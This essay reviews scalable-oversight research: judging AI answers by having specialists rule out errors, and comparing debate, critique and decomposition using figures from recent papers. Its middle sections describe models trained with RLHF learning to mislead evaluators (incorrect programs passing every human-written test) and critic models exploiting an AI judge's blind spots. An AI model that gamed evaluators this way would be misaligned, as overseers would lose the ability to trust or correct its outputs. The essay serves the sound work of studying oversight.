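One invalid step is enough to reject a proof, but confirming it requires checking every step. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, by Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), uses this asymmetry to compare AI models on mathematics that people cannot fully check. One model writes a question and answers it, and the other models look for an error in the answer. If no error is confirmed, the other models answer the question too, and the model that wrote it either accepts each answer or points out a specific error. A panel of models judges any alleged error. If the panel isn't unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate decides by examining the disputed claim, without having to certify the whole answer.

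Marro and colleagues call fields where ruling out works "witness-admitting". A witness is evidence, such as a counterexample or a failed software test, that proves an answer wrong and that someone can check from a short excerpt. They caution that subjective judgements and some claims that a thing exists lack such witnesses. They leave open whether the method suits ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

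The experiment covered eight models, 352 questions and 2,464 answers, and took about 90 hours of human work. Using a stronger model in place of an answer key, the researchers found agreement rates of 88% to 96% for critiques, while the models' own answers were right 16% to 99% of the time. They conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. However, the comparison favours the critics, because a critic choosing between "right" and "wrong" will often guess correctly, while a guess at the answer to an open mathematical question will rarely be correct (own reasoning).

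An answer that survives criticism can still be wrong. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The share was at most 0.4% among pairs from the strongest models, but this check cannot detect a mistake that both models make.

The asymmetry also applies more to arguments than to answers. A flawed proof may have a true conclusion, and an AI system may reach the right diagnosis by bad reasoning. "This step is wrong" is therefore not a complementary label, and treating it as one would sometimes rule out the right answer.

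For diagnosis by specialty, the asymmetry can run the other way, because a "yes" may take less evidence to establish than a "no" (own reasoning). One clear finding may be enough to confirm a heart attack, but "not cardiovascular" means that no heart condition explains the record, so the cardiologist has to consider all of them. Similarly, one faulty line shows that a component caused a failure, while "not our component" requires evidence about all of its code. Excluding a single disease can be easier, for instance if the disease always produces a particular test result and the patient's test doesn't show it.

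When one flaw is enough to reject an answer, a falsely reported flaw can cause a correct answer to be rejected. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper about people who question an AI system to test its claims, bases its guarantees on two error rates per round: how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If each check passes 40% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones, and the errors are independent, only 1% of false claims survive five checks, but 41% of true claims are rejected (own calculation). AI critics can add to these false alarms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes described problems that did not exist.

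### Judging answers outside one's own field

In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered difficult questions much better than the assistant alone or people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Participants may have done better simply by answering what they knew and trusting the assistant on the rest, a strategy that becomes less useful as models come to know everything the person knows.

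Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer themselves, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The model answered three of the four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before chatting with the model to 71% afterward, still below the model's 75%.

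These figures also show how well non-experts reject wrong answers. The model was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of those. They must also have failed to accept about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, so only about 41% of the answers they did not accept were wrong (own calculation). In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the chat.

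More time didn't solve the problem. In the second study, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions online for about 20 minutes each, after reading answers from a model that was right 75% of the time. Those who saw only the answers scored 74%, and those who also saw the model's suggestions for what to investigate scored 73%. In both groups, research increased people's confidence in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. In the first study, Recchia and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both options, which helped when the model was wrong but brought no significant gain overall.

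Partitioned supervision has an advantage here that Yin and colleagues do not emphasise. A cardiologist can answer "is this cardiovascular?" without seeing the AI system's answer, and so cannot be swayed by its arguments. It is cheaper to send each record to the specialist whose field the system chose, but a specialist who knows that records are selected this way can infer the system's answer. Mixing in randomly chosen records would help to hide it (own reasoning).

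The labels also don't depend on what the specialist thinks the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes that when feedback does depend on this, it should be interpreted in light of evaluators' beliefs about the system's behaviour, since those beliefs may be wrong.

Crowdworkers or an AI judge cannot safely replace a missing specialist. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that people without domain knowledge cannot reliably assess health advice or the analysis of a geopolitical crisis. In its experiments, a leading model not calibrated to expert judgements agreed with the experts' consensus far less than the calibrated system did, and repeated prompt changes did not close the gap.

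### When a system learns what experts can detect

If training rewards answers that evaluators accept, a system can earn more reward by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that evaluators overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn high ratings from people or from an automated rater that imitates them. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program.

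Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming result is the most relevant to experts who detect only some errors. People had checked programs mainly with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for.

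A later analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues found that the original code had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models received none of the story text. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the original code cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

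The original study still shows that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors after training, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens when the model and its reward have enough information.

A fixed list of options limits the problem. If each option has a reliable specialist and the hospital chooses among them at random, a system gains nothing by moving from one wrong answer to another. But if the hospital has no neurologist, none of the "no" replies can count against the answer "neurological". A system that always gave that answer would have an estimated accuracy of 100% on the "no" replies, although it would be right for only a quarter of the patients. A search that scored systems on those replies alone could find none that scored higher. The "yes" replies would reveal the error, since all of them would contradict the system's answer (own calculation).

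Open-ended outputs give a system many more ways to get past the experts. Rejecting one treatment plan leaves many others, including plans that have the same flaw in different words. The expert's reply is more useful if it identifies the faulty step, because the system can then revise that step and keep the rest. Marro and colleagues also let critics win by showing that important steps are missing or too unclear to check. This rule would penalise the unreadable programs in the study by Wen and colleagues, but it would also penalise correct answers with poor explanations.

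Models trained to criticise can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models with an AI judge and found that leading the judge to the true solution was considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting blind spots. Limiting critics to 150 words prevented this exploitation in the experiments, but also left them less room to explain subtle errors.

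### What other oversight methods ask of a person

Exclusion is one of several ways for people to supervise a system that knows more than they do. The table compares what each method requires (own summary):

| Method | What the person does | What the person must be able to judge | How an error can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Says that one answer is wrong | One field | No expert covers the answer |
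| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two outputs | Both outputs | Both are wrong, or the worse one looks better |
| Debate | Decides which of two AI debaters is right | Which argument holds up | The wrong side is more persuasive |
| Task decomposition | Solves or checks small parts of a task | Each part | The parts don't fit together |
| Weak supervision of a stronger model | Gives imperfect labels | Enough to beat guessing | The model copies the errors |

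A cardiologist can't say whether "respiratory" or "digestive" fits a record better, so asking for a preference may require knowledge the cardiologist lacks. "Not cardiovascular" settles only the comparisons between cardiovascular and another field. With four fields, those are three of the six possible pairs, and with 16 fields, they are 15 of 120 (own calculation).

Debate needs no specialist, and there is evidence that suggests it can help people outside their field. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consulting a single AI adviser,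 assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, did not help.

The gain is meaningful, but accuracy after the debate is low for a choice between two statements. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 68% (own calculation), so the result is compatible with guessing. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

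Researchers have rarely compared these methods on equal terms. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir et al., 2025) proposes measuring how much better an AI system scores when it tells the truth than when it deceives. If this measure is applied to simple win rates, the human judges in the debate experiment gave the true side an advantage of 15 percentage points. With K fields, error-free specialists and random exclusions, the advantage is 1/(K − 1), which is 33 points for four fields and 7 points for 16 (own calculation). These figures compare real people with ideal specialists, so they do not show which method works better in practice. A study cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did compare four oversight games, including debate, and found that oversight became less successful in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

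Exclusion can fill gaps in the other methods. A debate may narrow a long dispute to one claim, which a project can then send to a specialist in the relevant field. The specialist has to judge only that claim, and the project doesn't have to pick the specialist at random, because it is trying to settle the claim, not estimate accuracy.

Decomposition can turn a question that spans several fields into questions that each fit one. Yin and colleagues distinguish their method from decomposition because theirs also applies to tasks that are hard to divide, but a project could use both. The project would then depend on what Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, call part-to-complete generalization, the assumption that a complete solution is well aligned with human values if the solutions to its parts are. As the example of the payment and stock services shows,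 correct parts can still combine into an incorrect whole, so someone still has to test the combined result.

Exclusions can also serve as imperfect labels for training a stronger model. Researchers in weak supervision study whether such a model can outperform its supervisors, perhaps because the labels bring out knowledge it already has. But the model, like a classifier, can learn a blind spot that the specialists share. If the task has a list of answers, a project could also keep some replies from randomly chosen specialists out of training and use them to check systems trained by any of these methods.
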